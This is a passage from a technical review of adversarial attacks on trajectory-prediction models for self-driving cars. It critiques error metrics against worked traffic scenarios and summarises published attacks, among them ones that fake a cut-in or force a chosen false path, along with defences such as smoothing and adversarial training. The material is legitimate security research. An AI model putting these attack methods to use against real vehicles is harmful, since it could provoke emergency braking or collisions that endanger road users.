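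| B | 30 m ahead, 3 m/s slower | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 m towards the ego lane | No conflict |
| C | 10 m ahead, 3 m/s slower | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 m towards the ego lane | Gentle braking |
| D | Level, same speed | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.83 | 2.0 | 1.83 m towards the ego lane | Possible emergency braking |
| E | Level, same speed | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.83 | 2.0 | About 1.83 m away from the ego lane | Unforeseen collision |

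An attacker maximising ADE would rate A as highly as B and above the others, but the forecast in A only makes the space next to the ego vehicle look emptier than it is.

In B, the same drift is towards the ego vehicle. The other car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the ego vehicle at 18, so the distance between them shrinks from 30 metres to 21 over the three seconds. The predicted car crosses the ego vehicle's lane and leaves it on the far side by the end of the forecast. Even if the car stayed in the lane, the ego vehicle would take 8.5 seconds to catch up with it, slightly longer than the eight seconds that Apollo's planner looks ahead. At worst, the ADE of 3.5 metres might make a planner that requires a two-second following distance slow the ego vehicle slightly.

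C has the smallest ADE, and yet the planner has to act. After 2.5 seconds, the predicted drift is 2 metres, which is more than the 1.9 metres of free space, and the centres of the cars are only 2.5 metres apart along the road. The predicted car and the ego vehicle overlap. Avoiding this is easy. The bumpers start 5.5 metres apart and are closing at 3 metres per second, so the required braking is

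$$\frac{3^2}{2 \times 5.5} \approx 0.8\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which passengers would barely notice. If the ego vehicle were also travelling at 15 metres per second, the other car would stay 10 metres ahead and the same forecast would not produce a conflict at all.

In D, the cars are level and the predicted overlap begins after one second. To be behind the other car by then, the ego vehicle has to fall back 4.5 metres relative to it. If the two start at equal speeds, this requires braking at $2 \times 4.5 / 1^2 = 9$ m/s², close to a car's limit on a dry road. ADE is only about 30% higher than in C, but the required braking is 11 times as hard.

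Whether the ego vehicle brakes this hard depends on its planner. The predicted overlap is only 10 centimetres wide, so a planner that can move the car sideways within its lane might do that instead. Whether hard braking leads to a crash depends on the traffic behind. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 9 m/s² for one second, then corrects its forecast and holds its new speed. A driver following at 18 m/s who reacts after one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs a gap of a little over 10 metres to avoid a collision. With a longer gap, or with nobody behind, the false alarm only frightens the passengers.

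E has the same ADE and FDE as D, but in E the other car does move towards the ego lane, and the forecast does not make the planner brake or steer away. The forecast puts the car too far from the ego lane, so the lateral deviation has the same sign as in A. An attacker who maximised deviation towards the ego vehicle would never find E, and one who maximised deviation away from it would prefer A.

E is a violent swerve, since moving over by 1 metre in the first half-second takes at least 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration. A more ordinary cut-in gives the same result. If the level car drifts over by 0.4 metres at each step, as in C's forecast, but is predicted to go straight, ADE is 1.4 metres and the cars touch after about 2.4 seconds. The ego vehicle makes a new forecast every half-second, so the forecast would have to stay wrong for most of that time.

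FDE reflects harm even less well than ADE in this example. It is highest for the two harmless forecasts, lower for the one that requires gentle braking, and lowest for the two dangerous ones. Under Argoverse's 2-metre limit for endpoints, A, B and C count as misses, but D and E narrowly pass.

### The half-lane threshold

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an average deviation of more than half a lane width, about 1.85 metres, is likely to have real-world impact, because the last predicted position is then probably in a different lane. This may change the ego vehicle's decision.

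The five cases contradict this in both directions. Cases A and B are far above the threshold but require no response. Cases C, D and E are below it, including the two in which somebody could get hurt.

Part of the problem is that the threshold is based on the predicted car entering a different lane, rather than on a conflict with another vehicle. If a predicted path drifts steadily over six points and the average deviation is 1.85 metres, it ends about 3.2 metres to the side, well inside the next lane. But the predicted car would conflict with a vehicle alongside it after moving only 1.9 metres by the last point, which corresponds to an average deviation of 1.1 metres. The "different lane" can also be on the side away from the ego vehicle, as in A.

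In Zhang and colleagues' own main example, the adversarial vehicle drives alongside the ego vehicle, and the attack raises the average deviation towards the ego vehicle's path from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, which is still below the threshold. By their calculation, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 12 m/s², harder than most cars can, to stay behind the point where the paths cross. After they retrained the model to resist such attacks, the deviation fell to 0.91 metres, about half the threshold, but the required braking was still 6 m/s². The average probably includes several forecasts that caused no trouble, because the attack ran for three seconds and the predicted path crossed the ego vehicle's only near the beginning.

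They also seem to apply the threshold to errors along the direction of travel, where half a lane width has no special meaning. A car travelling at 18 metres per second covers that distance, 1.85 metres, in about a tenth of a second. On NGSIM's highway recordings, GRIP++ placed vehicles an average of 5.3 metres behind their real positions without any attack, so by this standard ordinary highway forecasts would already be likely to have real-world impact.

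A different threshold would not reliably identify the dangerous attacks, because the size of error that matters depends on the space between the two vehicles at each moment, which varies between traffic scenes. The share of attacks with errors above 1.85 metres is still useful for describing how large the errors were, but not for estimating how many attacks would have been dangerous.

### When the reference future is out of reach

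In tests on recorded traffic, a large measured error may not be a real prediction error. These tests usually compare the prediction with the path that the car took in the recording. That path followed from the car's original history, which the attack changes. A car that had actually driven the altered history might not be able to follow the recorded path.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), for example, tried to keep a recorded left turn drivable when altering the approach to it. If the altered approach makes the turn impossible, a forecast without a left turn is right, but the test still measures its error against the recorded turn, so the error is large.

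A small calculation shows how large such an error can be. Suppose a car is travelling straight at 15 metres per second and the attack moves only its last observed position, by 0.75 metres to the left. The car covers 7.5 metres between observations, so it appears to move 1 metre left for every 10 metres forward. A simple prediction model that assumes the car will repeat its last step places it 1.5 metres to the left of the recorded path at the first forecast point and 5.25 metres at the sixth. ADE is 3.4 metres, nearly as high as in A and B.

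A real car at that position, moving left at 1.5 metres per second, could not be back on the recorded path half a second later, because that would take a sideways acceleration of 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The driver could return to the original line over the next two or three seconds, and the forecast would then be wrong. But that error should be measured from the path the car could drive, which the recording doesn't contain.

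Zhang and colleagues' attack is partly protected against this, because its limits also apply across the join with the recorded future and would rule out the 0.75-metre shift. But when recordings are noisy or contain unusual manoeuvres, limits taken from the data can be loose enough to allow an impossible join.

Cao and colleagues raise the related concern that an attack may change the trajectory history so much that it shows a different manoeuvre. The changed forecast may then be correct, in which case it is not evidence of a weakness in the model.

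Schumann and colleagues' solution is to alter the future path along with the history, which guarantees that the attacker has a drivable future close to the recorded one. This does not completely fix the measurement, because their formula for ADE still compares the forecast with the recorded future, and the attacker's actual path may lie up to 0.9 metres to the side of it. The constraint on the future path also penalises only sideways differences, so the car may be ahead of or behind its recorded position.

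For a real attacker, prediction error should be computed against the path they intend to drive next, because that would measure the deception directly. An attacker who plans to fake a lane change and then continue straight must know that they can do so from where the altered history leaves them.

The ego vehicle's reaction can also make the recorded future irrelevant, a point that *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* makes about ordinary evaluation. The forecast influences how the ego vehicle drives, and other drivers respond to that, so their true future depends partly on the forecast. A recording does not include these responses. This omission matters little for a single forecast of the attacker's own car, but more for a long attack or one that targets the forecast of a third vehicle, whose driver may brake when the ego vehicle does.

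### Averages over several predicted paths

ADE becomes harder still to interpret when the model predicts several possible paths. Schumann and colleagues, for instance, had their model generate 100 equally likely paths in each scene and averaged the error over all of them:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert p_k^{(j)} - s_k \rVert_2,$$

where $K$ is the number of predicted paths and $p_k^{(j)}$ is the position at step $k$ on path $j$.

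Suppose a model predicts six paths for the other car in D. Five correctly show it going straight ahead, and the sixth is the dangerous false path. The average ADE over the six paths is 0.31 metres. If the model predicts 100 paths and only that one is false, the average is less than 2 centimetres. The minADE is zero in both cases. If the planner tries to avoid every predicted path, it faces the same conflict as before and may brake just as hard.

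A large average error can also be harmless. If five of the six paths drift away from the ego vehicle, as in A, and the sixth is correct, the average ADE is 2.9 metres, but the planner has nothing to avoid.

The same weakness appears with hidden manoeuvres. If the other car is moving into the ego vehicle's lane, as in E, and one of the six paths shows this, minADE is again zero. A planner that considers all six paths takes the lane change into account, but one that acts only on the most probable path may miss it. The ego vehicle could therefore avoid the collision with one planner and crash with the other, even though the forecast and the ADE are the same.

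Which error matters therefore depends on how the planner uses the set of paths. Zhang and colleagues' choice of the most probable path suits a planner that acts on that path alone. The planner in Da and colleagues' tests received all six paths for every vehicle. For such a planner, an attack that raises the average ADE by spreading the paths out may only make the forecast more cautious. Da and colleagues reward a wide spread at busy junctions, and their combined score of accuracy and spread correlated weakly but positively with driving performance (0.18 to 0.27, depending on the prediction model).

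Signed deviations can cancel across paths as well as along a single path. If three paths drift 2 metres left and three drift 2 metres right, the average lateral deviation is zero, even though half of the paths may run into the ego vehicle.

### What distance objectives are good for

The definitions show that a large error can be harmless and a smaller one dangerous, but not how often this happens in traffic. Da and colleagues' results suggest that it happens often for ordinary errors. In their nuScenes scenarios, higher accuracy, measured by ADE, went with slightly worse overall driving performance (correlations of −0.34 to −0.40) and had almost no relation to the collision score. The negative correlation is odd, but it may be a side effect of speed, because fast traffic produces both larger errors in metres and better efficiency scores.

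*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* reports a more favourable result for ADE, which correlated strongly with driving performance when measured in an interactive simulation where the ego vehicle acted on the forecasts. So ADE may be a reasonable guide when it reflects the situations that the ego vehicle's own driving produces.

Both findings concern errors that models make without an attack. An attacker chooses errors deliberately, and an optimiser that maximises only the size of the error will increase it in whichever way is easiest, for example by pushing the forecast away from the ego vehicle. A correlation found in ordinary traffic therefore need not hold under attack. In tests by Schumann and colleagues, attacks that maximised ADE could reduce the number of predicted collisions.

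Distance objectives still have advantages. Like ordinary benchmark scores, they require no planner, which helps because the planners in commercial self-driving cars are mostly secret. With an objective based on one particular planner, it would also be unclear whether the attack had found a fault in the prediction model or in that planner. Ivanovic and Pavone criticise planner-based evaluation for this reason, and add that a planner may need forecasts in a certain format, which gives an unfair advantage to models that happen to produce it.

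Prediction error in metres is also convenient to optimise because it changes smoothly with the predicted positions, so projected gradient descent has a direction to follow from the start. A slight change in the history usually doesn't change whether two cars overlap, so the gradient of a collision count is usually zero. This is a good reason not to maximise collision counts, but it only weakly supports ADE in particular, because the distance between the predicted path and the ego vehicle's planned path is just as easy to differentiate.

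Errors in metres can also be compared between models, provided that the forecasts cover the same length of time. If a predicted car drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, ADE is 1.75 metres over the three seconds of an Apolloscape forecast and 3.25 metres over the six seconds of a nuScenes forecast, although the mistake is identical. With the same data, horizon and limits on the perturbation, a model whose forecasts move by 20 centimetres under attack is more stable than one whose forecasts move by 4 metres. This comparison is useful for improving the model, whatever the planner does. Prediction error could even support a safety guarantee, because a proof that no permitted perturbation moves any predicted position by 1.9 metres would rule out the false alarm in D for every planner. Failing to find a larger error with an attack is much weaker evidence, because a better attack might succeed.

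Some attackers don't know the ego vehicle's plan well enough to aim a false path at it. In C, an error of 3 metres per second in its assumed speed is enough to remove the conflict. An attacker who maximises lateral deviation instead needs to know only which side the ego vehicle is on. But a larger deviation isn't always more harmful. In B, the predicted car enters the ego vehicle's path after drifting 1.9 metres and leaves it after 5.5. A forecast that drifted 3.7 metres and stopped would have a lower lateral deviation, but it would block the lane for the rest of the three seconds.

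## Recorded-traffic tests that maximise prediction error

Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from tests on recorded traffic, which need no car, simulator or planner. A researcher takes a few seconds of a recording, picks one vehicle as the adversarial vehicle, and runs the prediction model on the unaltered scene. An optimiser then repeatedly alters that vehicle's past positions within the permitted limits and reruns the model, to push the forecast as far as possible from the recorded path. The result is the prediction error in metres without and with the attack. Every other road user, including the ego vehicle, keeps to its recorded path.

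### The first results

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 100 randomly chosen scenes from each of their three datasets. They attacked three then-current models: GRIP++ (2019), FQA (2020) and Trajectron++ (2020). Trajectron++ also has a version that uses a map, which only nuScenes provides, so there were ten combinations of model and dataset. In each scene they ran six white-box attacks on a single forecast, each maximising one of ADE, FDE, or the deviation to the left, right, front or rear.

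On average, they report, ADE rose by 167% and FDE by 150%. The average covers very different cases, as the ADE in metres without and with the attack shows:

| Model | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

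The smallest increase in error is 27% (GRIP++ on NGSIM) and the largest is 443% (Trajectron++ on Apolloscape). Some of that spread comes from differences in error before the attack. On Apolloscape, the attack added similar amounts of error to both models, 5.8 metres for Trajectron++ and 5.2 metres for GRIP++, but the percentage increases were 443% and 262% because Trajectron++ was more accurate to begin with.

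The average deviation exceeded the half-lane threshold of 1.85 metres in 62.2% of the attacks. Some forecasts already exceeded this threshold before the attack. For example, GRIP++'s rearward error on NGSIM was 5.30 metres without an attack, and the attack that maximised this error raised it to only 5.85 metres.

Attacks did less damage when spread over three seconds. The share above the threshold on Apolloscape fell from 53.6% to 22%. The average sideways deviation fell from 2.49 to 0.95 metres, about a quarter of a lane, and the average deviation along the road fell from 6.31 to 1.55 metres. ADE still rose by 142%, so the forecasts remained poor, but a typical one no longer put the car in another lane.

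### Which models and scenes are vulnerable

A model's accuracy in ordinary traffic did not predict its accuracy under attack. Trajectron++ had by far the lowest error on Apolloscape and NGSIM without an attack, but FQA did better on both under attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FQA benefits from being crude, because it relies mostly on the last two positions and altering earlier ones has little effect. Trajectron++ also uses speeds and accelerations, so changing one position alters several of its inputs. *SA-Attack* likewise found Trajectron++ more accurate than GRIP++ in normal traffic but more sensitive to attack.

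Zhang and colleagues recommend giving models a map, since an attacker can't alter it by driving. A map makes forecasts more accurate, but it isn't clear that it makes them harder for an attacker to change. With the map, Trajectron++ had a lower error on nuScenes both with and without an attack, but the attack added 4.1 metres to its error with the map and 3.4 metres without it. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the attack added about 1.6 metres to AgentFormer's error whether or not it had a map.

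Some of the prediction error measured under attack would occur even without the attack. In Apolloscape scenes where vehicles accelerated or braked at more than 1 m/s² on average, ADE was 31% higher than in calmer scenes when there was no attack, and 20% higher under attack. These scenes typically involved turns at junctions or stops at stop lines. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a car brakes for a stop sign, but all three models predict that it will continue at a steady speed.

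Cao and colleagues found higher miss rates in faster traffic, where the same misjudgement produces a larger error in metres. Their attacks also worked better on straighter roads, probably because a turning car has less freedom to vary its path.

### Results with drivable paths

Cao and colleagues repeated the test on all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. Besides ADE and FDE they measured the miss rate, which is the share of forecasts too far from the real path to count as correct, and the off-road rate, the share that leave the drivable area. For AgentFormer (2021) with a map, the results were:

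| Attack | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 3.81 | 28.2% | 4.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 2.34 | 4.78 | 34.3% | 6.6% |
| The same with corrected limits | 1.88 | 3.89 | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| Cao and colleagues' attack | 3.39 | 5.75 | 44.0% | 10.4% |

About 10% of the paths in the second row were undrivable, and with realistic limits the attack lost nearly all its effect on all four measures. The same was true for the other three models they tested, where the corrected attack added at most 7 centimetres to ADE. Their own attack, on the driver's inputs, had a much larger effect and also raised Trajectron++'s miss rate from 35.1% to 57.2% with a map and from 41.1% to 76.8% without one.

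The off-road rate doubled, but off-road forecasts may be the easiest errors for a self-driving car to catch. Software could discard them or give them little weight because they contradict the map, whereas false forecasts that stay on the road are harder to recognise.

*SA-Attack* first searches for a path shape that causes large prediction errors, starting from 20 random perturbations. Only then does it make the path drivable, by simulating a car that follows the shape as closely as its steering allows. The simulated path must end at the first position of the car's recorded future, so that the altered history runs smoothly into what the car did next.

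In 100 scenes each from nuScenes and Apolloscape, this attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82% across versions of GRIP++ and Trajectron++. None of its paths required an acceleration above 1.8 m/s², which is gentle driving. About 10% of the paths from Zhang and colleagues' attack required more than 6 m/s², roughly the limit *SA-Attack* gives for an ordinary car. The gentler attack was about as effective against GRIP++ and clearly more effective against Trajectron++. Together with Cao and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that attacks can cause large errors without impossible driving, at least for these models.

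### Why the numbers don't compare across papers

The 120% for *SA-Attack* is the rise in total error over all five combinations of model and dataset. The same calculation on Zhang and colleagues' ten combinations gives 97%, so it would be wrong to conclude from 120% and 167% that *SA-Attack* is the weaker attack.

Errors in metres aren't safe to compare either. All three groups tested Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes, with the same history length and horizon:

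| Test | Attack | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Their own | 2.69 → 6.81 | 5.39 → 11.8 |
| *SA-Attack* | Its own | 1.99 → 5.34 | 5.38 → 10.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues' | 1.88 → 2.53 | 4.10 → 5.03 |
| Cao and colleagues | Their own | 1.88 → 3.20 | 4.10 → 8.56 |

Zhang and colleagues' attack added 4.1 metres to ADE in their own test and less than 0.7 metres when Cao and colleagues ran it. Cao and colleagues ran the optimiser for 30 rounds instead of 100, and the two groups used different scenes and may have scored the model's multiple predicted paths differently. It is unclear whether these differences are enough to explain the sixfold gap.

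Miss rates vary even more. Without an attack, the rate for this model was 2% in *SA-Attack* and 35.1% in Cao and colleagues' test, although the ADE was nearly the same. The two groups must have counted misses differently. Comparisons between attacks are therefore meaningful only when one group ran them all under the same conditions.

### Tests since 2025

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues returned to Trajectron++ in 2025, using 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator. The forecasts reach only 1.2 seconds ahead, which keeps all the errors small. When the attacks had to keep paths drivable and protect the future manoeuvre, the one designed to maximise ADE raised it from 0.12 to 0.25 metres, but the one designed to maximise FDE raised ADE to 0.58 metres. The first attack therefore missed the highest ADE possible under those constraints.

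Their explanation is that FDE depends only on the last predicted position, which usually has the largest error, so its gradient isn't diluted by the smaller errors before it. The errors in all these tests are lower bounds on the worst case, because each search ran for a fixed number of rounds and a different search could find larger errors.

The newest model in these tests is ADAPT, from 2023, which Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues attacked in 2026. It seemed almost immune in the roundabout scenes, unlike Trajectron++, but in the left-turn scenes it was the more vulnerable of the two. An attack limited to 0.25 metres raised ADAPT's error there from 1.17 to 1.87 metres, and Trajectron++'s only from 0.47 to 0.66. The researchers had trained each model separately for the two kinds of scene, so each model's vulnerability evidently depends on the training data and the traffic as well as on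 its design.

All these models are small by current standards and were trained on public recordings. Companies such as Waymo have since moved to large models trained on their own data. The figures above are good evidence about research models from 2019 to 2023, but they are a poor basis for estimating how today's robotaxis would react.

### Smoothing, data augmentation and detection

Zhang and colleagues' defences exploit the frequent changes of acceleration in their adversarial paths. The simplest is smoothing, which replaces each observed position with the mean of itself and its two neighbours:

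$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1}}{3} = s_i + \frac{s_{i+1} - 2s_i + s_{i-1}}{3}$$

The last fraction is one third of the acceleration times the square of the time step. Smoothing reduces a zigzag of 0.3 metres either side of a straight line to 0.1 metres. A steady sideways drift has no acceleration, so smoothing leaves it unchanged and doesn't hinder an attacker who uses one. Smoothing also distorts normal driving. With positions half a second apart, a car braking at 4 m/s² appears 33 centimetres behind its true position, which makes it harder to tell when it started to brake.

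Data augmentation adds random perturbations to half of the training paths so that the model also trains on irregular driving. Zhang and colleagues tested data augmentation and smoothing on Apolloscape against an attacker who knew about both defences and accounted for the smoothing when computing the gradient.

Smoothing every path without retraining the model cut the error under attack by 13% but raised the error in normal traffic by 28%, because the training data contained no smoothed paths. Using smoothing and augmentation during training worked better, cutting the error under attack by 26% and raising it in normal traffic by 11%. Augmentation alone reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24%, while FQA benefited more from smoothing, which steadies the last two positions.

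Smoothing only the paths flagged by an acceleration detector cut the added prediction error in normal traffic from 28% to 6%, even though the detector wrongly flagged 27% of normal paths. This selective smoothing kept nearly all of the benefit under attack (12%). The detector, a simple threshold on the variance of acceleration, also worked better than a trained classifier.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. GRIP++ on Apolloscape has an ADE of 1.97 metres normally and 7.14 metres under attack. If the defence used in training had its average effect on this model, the error would fall by about 1.9 metres on each attacked forecast and rise by about 0.2 metres on each normal one. The model's average error would improve only if more than one forecast in ten were under attack, which no car on a public road is likely to experience. A manufacturer might still accept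 the larger error on normal forecasts to prevent a rare crash, but it would need to know that the defence prevents crashes, which a lower ADE doesn't show.

Augmentation need not reduce accuracy. When Cao and colleagues used their method to generate additional drivable paths for training, AgentFormer's ADE in ordinary traffic fell from 1.83 to 1.69 metres. They did not report how the model trained on these paths performed under attack.

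### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence in image recognition. At every training step, the program attacks the current model and then adjusts the model to predict correctly in spite of the attack. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for its training loss on a recorded future $s$, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta \in S}\ L_{\theta}(H + \delta,\, s).$$

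Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and because a model trained to resist attacks with one objective may still be vulnerable to attacks with another.

Cao and colleagues retrained AgentFormer on their own attack, which reduced its ADE under that attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres. They describe this as a 54% gain in robustness, apparently because it removes 0.85 of the 1.56 metres that the attack had added. The miss rate fell from 44.0% to 36.4% under attack but rose from 28.2% to 35.1% in ordinary traffic. The gap between the two rates nearly closed, but about half of the narrowing came from the increase in ordinary traffic, where the off-road rate also rose, from 4.7% to 8.1%. Training on Zhang and colleagues' attack gave worse results in both conditions, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the undrivable paths it produces.

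In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) try to remove this drawback of adversarial training, which they trace to three causes. First, many prediction models draw random numbers to produce several possible paths. This randomness obscures the gradient and weakens the attacks used in training, so they generate those attacks using the most likely value instead of a random draw. Second, the attacks change as the model changes, and a model that sees only shifting, corrupted histories may learn to ignore the history altogether. They demonstrated this with a model that had to complete handwritten digits from one corner. After training on data corrupted by adversarial noise, it drew the same digit whatever the corner showed. To prevent this, they train on clean and attacked histories together and penalise the model if its internal representations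 of the two differ too much. Third, adversarial training tends to overfit, so they add extra drivable paths to the training data.

With the defence, AgentFormer reportedly performed 46% better under attack than the ordinary model and only 3% worse on clean data, a far better trade-off than any earlier defence achieved. However, the attack limits only the size of the perturbation and does not require that a car could drive the resulting path, so some of the 46% improvement may come from resisting histories that no attacker could produce.

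Cao, Xu and colleagues also argue that Zhang and colleagues' defences weaken against an attacker who adapts to them. Defences in image recognition often have this weakness, but Zhang and colleagues' attacker had already adapted to the smoothing. A stronger adaptive attack might well do better, though showing this would take another experiment.

### Randomised smoothing

The most recent defence is randomised smoothing, the averaging of forecasts over noisy histories that Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues brought to trajectory prediction in 2026. It needs no retraining. With a prediction model $f$ and random noise $\varepsilon_i$ in each of $N$ copies of the history, the forecast becomes:

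$$g(H) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(H + \varepsilon_i)$$

If an attack depends on a narrow set of positions that happen to mislead the model, most of the noisy copies fall outside that set and the average moves back towards a normal forecast. The price is $N$ runs of the model for every forecast. The researchers compared noise on the positions with noise on the driver's inputs, which keeps the noisy paths drivable. With attacks of up to 0.25 metres and the smallest amount of noise, the ADE in metres was:

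| Scenes and model | Smoothing | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, Trajectron++ | None | 0.12 | 4.99 |
| | Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| | Inputs, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Roundabout, ADAPT | None | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| | Positions | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| | Inputs | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Left turn, ADAPT | None | 1.17 | 1.87 |
| | Inputs | 1.16 | 1.51 |

According to the paper's abstract, robustness improves without a loss of accuracy in normal traffic. That holds for ADAPT with noise on the inputs. For Trajectron++ at roundabouts, the error in normal traffic roughly triples, an exception the researchers acknowledge. But the increase is only 20 to 30 centimetres, while the error under attack falls by several metres, so this may be the best trade-off in the table.

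Adding the wrong kind of noise as a defence can increase prediction error more than the attack does. Noise on the positions nearly tripled ADAPT's error at roundabouts when there was no attack. For Trajectron++, adding stronger noise to the inputs without retraining the model raised the error under attack to 10.60 metres, twice the error with no defence. An engineer would have to tune the method separately for each model.

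The description of the attack in this experiment doesn't mention the smoothing. If the attack didn't account for it, an attacker who optimised against the averaged forecast might recover some of the lost effect. Randomised smoothing has a theoretical advantage, because for small perturbations one can compute a region that will contain the averaged forecast with high probability, however the attacker chooses them. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues leave open whether that region would be small enough to be useful in traffic.

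### From prediction error to driving

Cao and colleagues also measured error with Ivanovic and Pavone's planning-aware metrics, which weight each error by how strongly it affects the ego vehicle's planning cost. Under their attack, AgentFormer's weighted ADE rose from 1.38 to 2.05 metres, or 49%, while its plain ADE rose by 85%. For Trajectron++, the increases were 49% and 70%. This suggests that a good part of the added error had little effect on planning cost, as one would expect from an attack that maximises only distance error.

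However, the weights are calculated from the recorded scene, and the ego vehicle in the recording never receives the false forecast, so nobody reacts to it. These tests can measure how far a small change in one car's history moves a model's forecast, but not any effect on driving.

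## Recorded-traffic tests that aim at a chosen false prediction

Researchers can also use recorded traffic to search for a particular false forecast, such as a cut-in that will not happen. They still alter one vehicle's history and rerun the prediction model, but they optimise for the chosen forecast instead of the largest error. This needs no planner, although aiming for a collision requires the ego vehicle's recorded path.

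### A false manoeuvre

In *DTP-Attack*, Li and colleagues choose the manoeuvre that the forecast should show. A car driving straight should appear to turn, or a car at a steady speed should appear to accelerate or brake. They measure this with the signed deviation $D$ that Zhang and colleagues introduced, but turn it into a yes-or-no criterion. The answer is yes if $D$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The search looks for the history $H'$ that gets a yes and is closest to the original history $H$:

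$$\min_{H'} \lVert H' - H \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(H') > \theta$$

This search looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a given error, so it measures how little the attacker has to change. An attack that maximises error instead keeps the perturbation size fixed and looks for the largest error it can cause.

Li and colleagues set $\theta$ at 2 metres for sideways errors and 3 metres for errors along the road. They tested 100 scenes from each dataset, with these results for a false move to the left:

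| Model | Dataset | Average leftward deviation (m) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 0.23 → 2.13 | 81% |
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | −0.01 → 2.03 | 76% |
| Trajectron++ without map | nuScenes | −0.30 → 2.03 | 78% |
| Trajectron++ without map | Apolloscape | 0.01 → 2.33 | 80% |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | −0.11 → 2.01 | 41% |

The deviations end just above 2 metres because the search stops there, so they reflect the threshold, not the weakness of the models. The success rate, which covers all lane deviations, is more informative. An attack counts as a success only if a model of vehicle dynamics confirms that a car could drive the path. The average deviation passed the threshold in every row, so most failures were probably undrivable paths. Such paths would make up about a fifth of the attacks at best and more than half at worst, although Li and colleagues expected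 paths close to real ones to be drivable.

The low rate for Trajectron++ with a map is the clearest sign so far that a map makes an attack harder. When the attack aimed for a large ADE instead of a false manoeuvre, the map version's ADE rose only from 1.99 to 4.05 metres, below the 7.5-metre threshold for nuScenes. Without the map, it rose from 3.84 to 8.15 metres. However, Zhang and colleagues' attack had added more error to the version with a map.

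Across all five rows, ADE rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. The perturbations were small, but their exact size is unclear because Li and colleagues report a "mean squared error" of 0.12 to 0.45 metres between the original and altered paths, and a mean square should be in square metres. If the numbers are mean squares, the typical displacement was 0.35 to 0.67 metres. Li and colleagues also report that their search did better than particle swarm optimisation, but they confined particle swarm optimisation to a region sized using their own attack's results.

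An average sideways deviation of 2 metres is large. A forecast that drifts steadily enough to reach that average over the 12 points used with nuScenes ends 3.7 metres to the side, a full lane away. The 3-metre threshold along the road marks a much less serious error. A constant speed error of 0.9 metres per second, or about 3 km/h, puts the forecast off by an average of 3 metres over six seconds. Li and colleagues describe such errors as predictions of significant acceleration or braking, but a planner would rarely need to respond to them.

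They also argue that a false left turn would make a self-driving car in the lane to the left brake hard, but the criterion doesn't depend on whether such a car is there.

Because the search needs no gradient, it could use a better criterion, namely whether the other car is predicted to overlap the ego vehicle's planned path. It would then find the smallest change in driving that causes a false alarm. Li and colleagues did not try this criterion, and finding a first path that meets it might take many random attempts.

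### A chosen path

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023) let the attacker specify the entire false path. They argue that an attack that maximises error may put the predicted path in a lane where it endangers nobody. In their example, the attacker makes the car behind predict that the attacker will accelerate into the gap between two other cars, which might cause those cars to speed up or leave their lanes.

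If $y_k$ is the target position at step $k$, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta \in S} \sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k \lVert p_k - y_k \rVert_2, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k = 1.$$

The weights $w_k$ let the attacker choose how much each position matters. An attacker who cares only where the predicted path ends gives the last positions more weight, as Tan and colleagues did in their tests.

The attack is white-box and uses the same limits as Zhang and colleagues' attack. When a path breaks a limit, it shrinks the perturbation of each position separately, so one bad position need not weaken all the others. With 100 scenes from each dataset, no maps and up to 100 rounds of optimisation, the averages were:

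| Model | Dataset | Target to real path (m) | Forecast to target under attack (m) | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | Apolloscape | 2.36 | 0.14 | 19 |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 1.53 | 0.11 | 13 |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 2.70 | 0.28 | 162 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.94 | 0.03 | 145 |

The forecasts landed within 30 centimetres of the targets on average, which is precise enough to fake a conflict if the attacker leaves some margin. If two cars are side by side in neighbouring lanes with 1.9 metres between them, a target path that drifts 2 metres towards the ego vehicle overlaps it by only 10 centimetres, and a miss of 14 centimetres could remove the overlap. A target path that drifts 2.5 metres would give the attacker more room for error.

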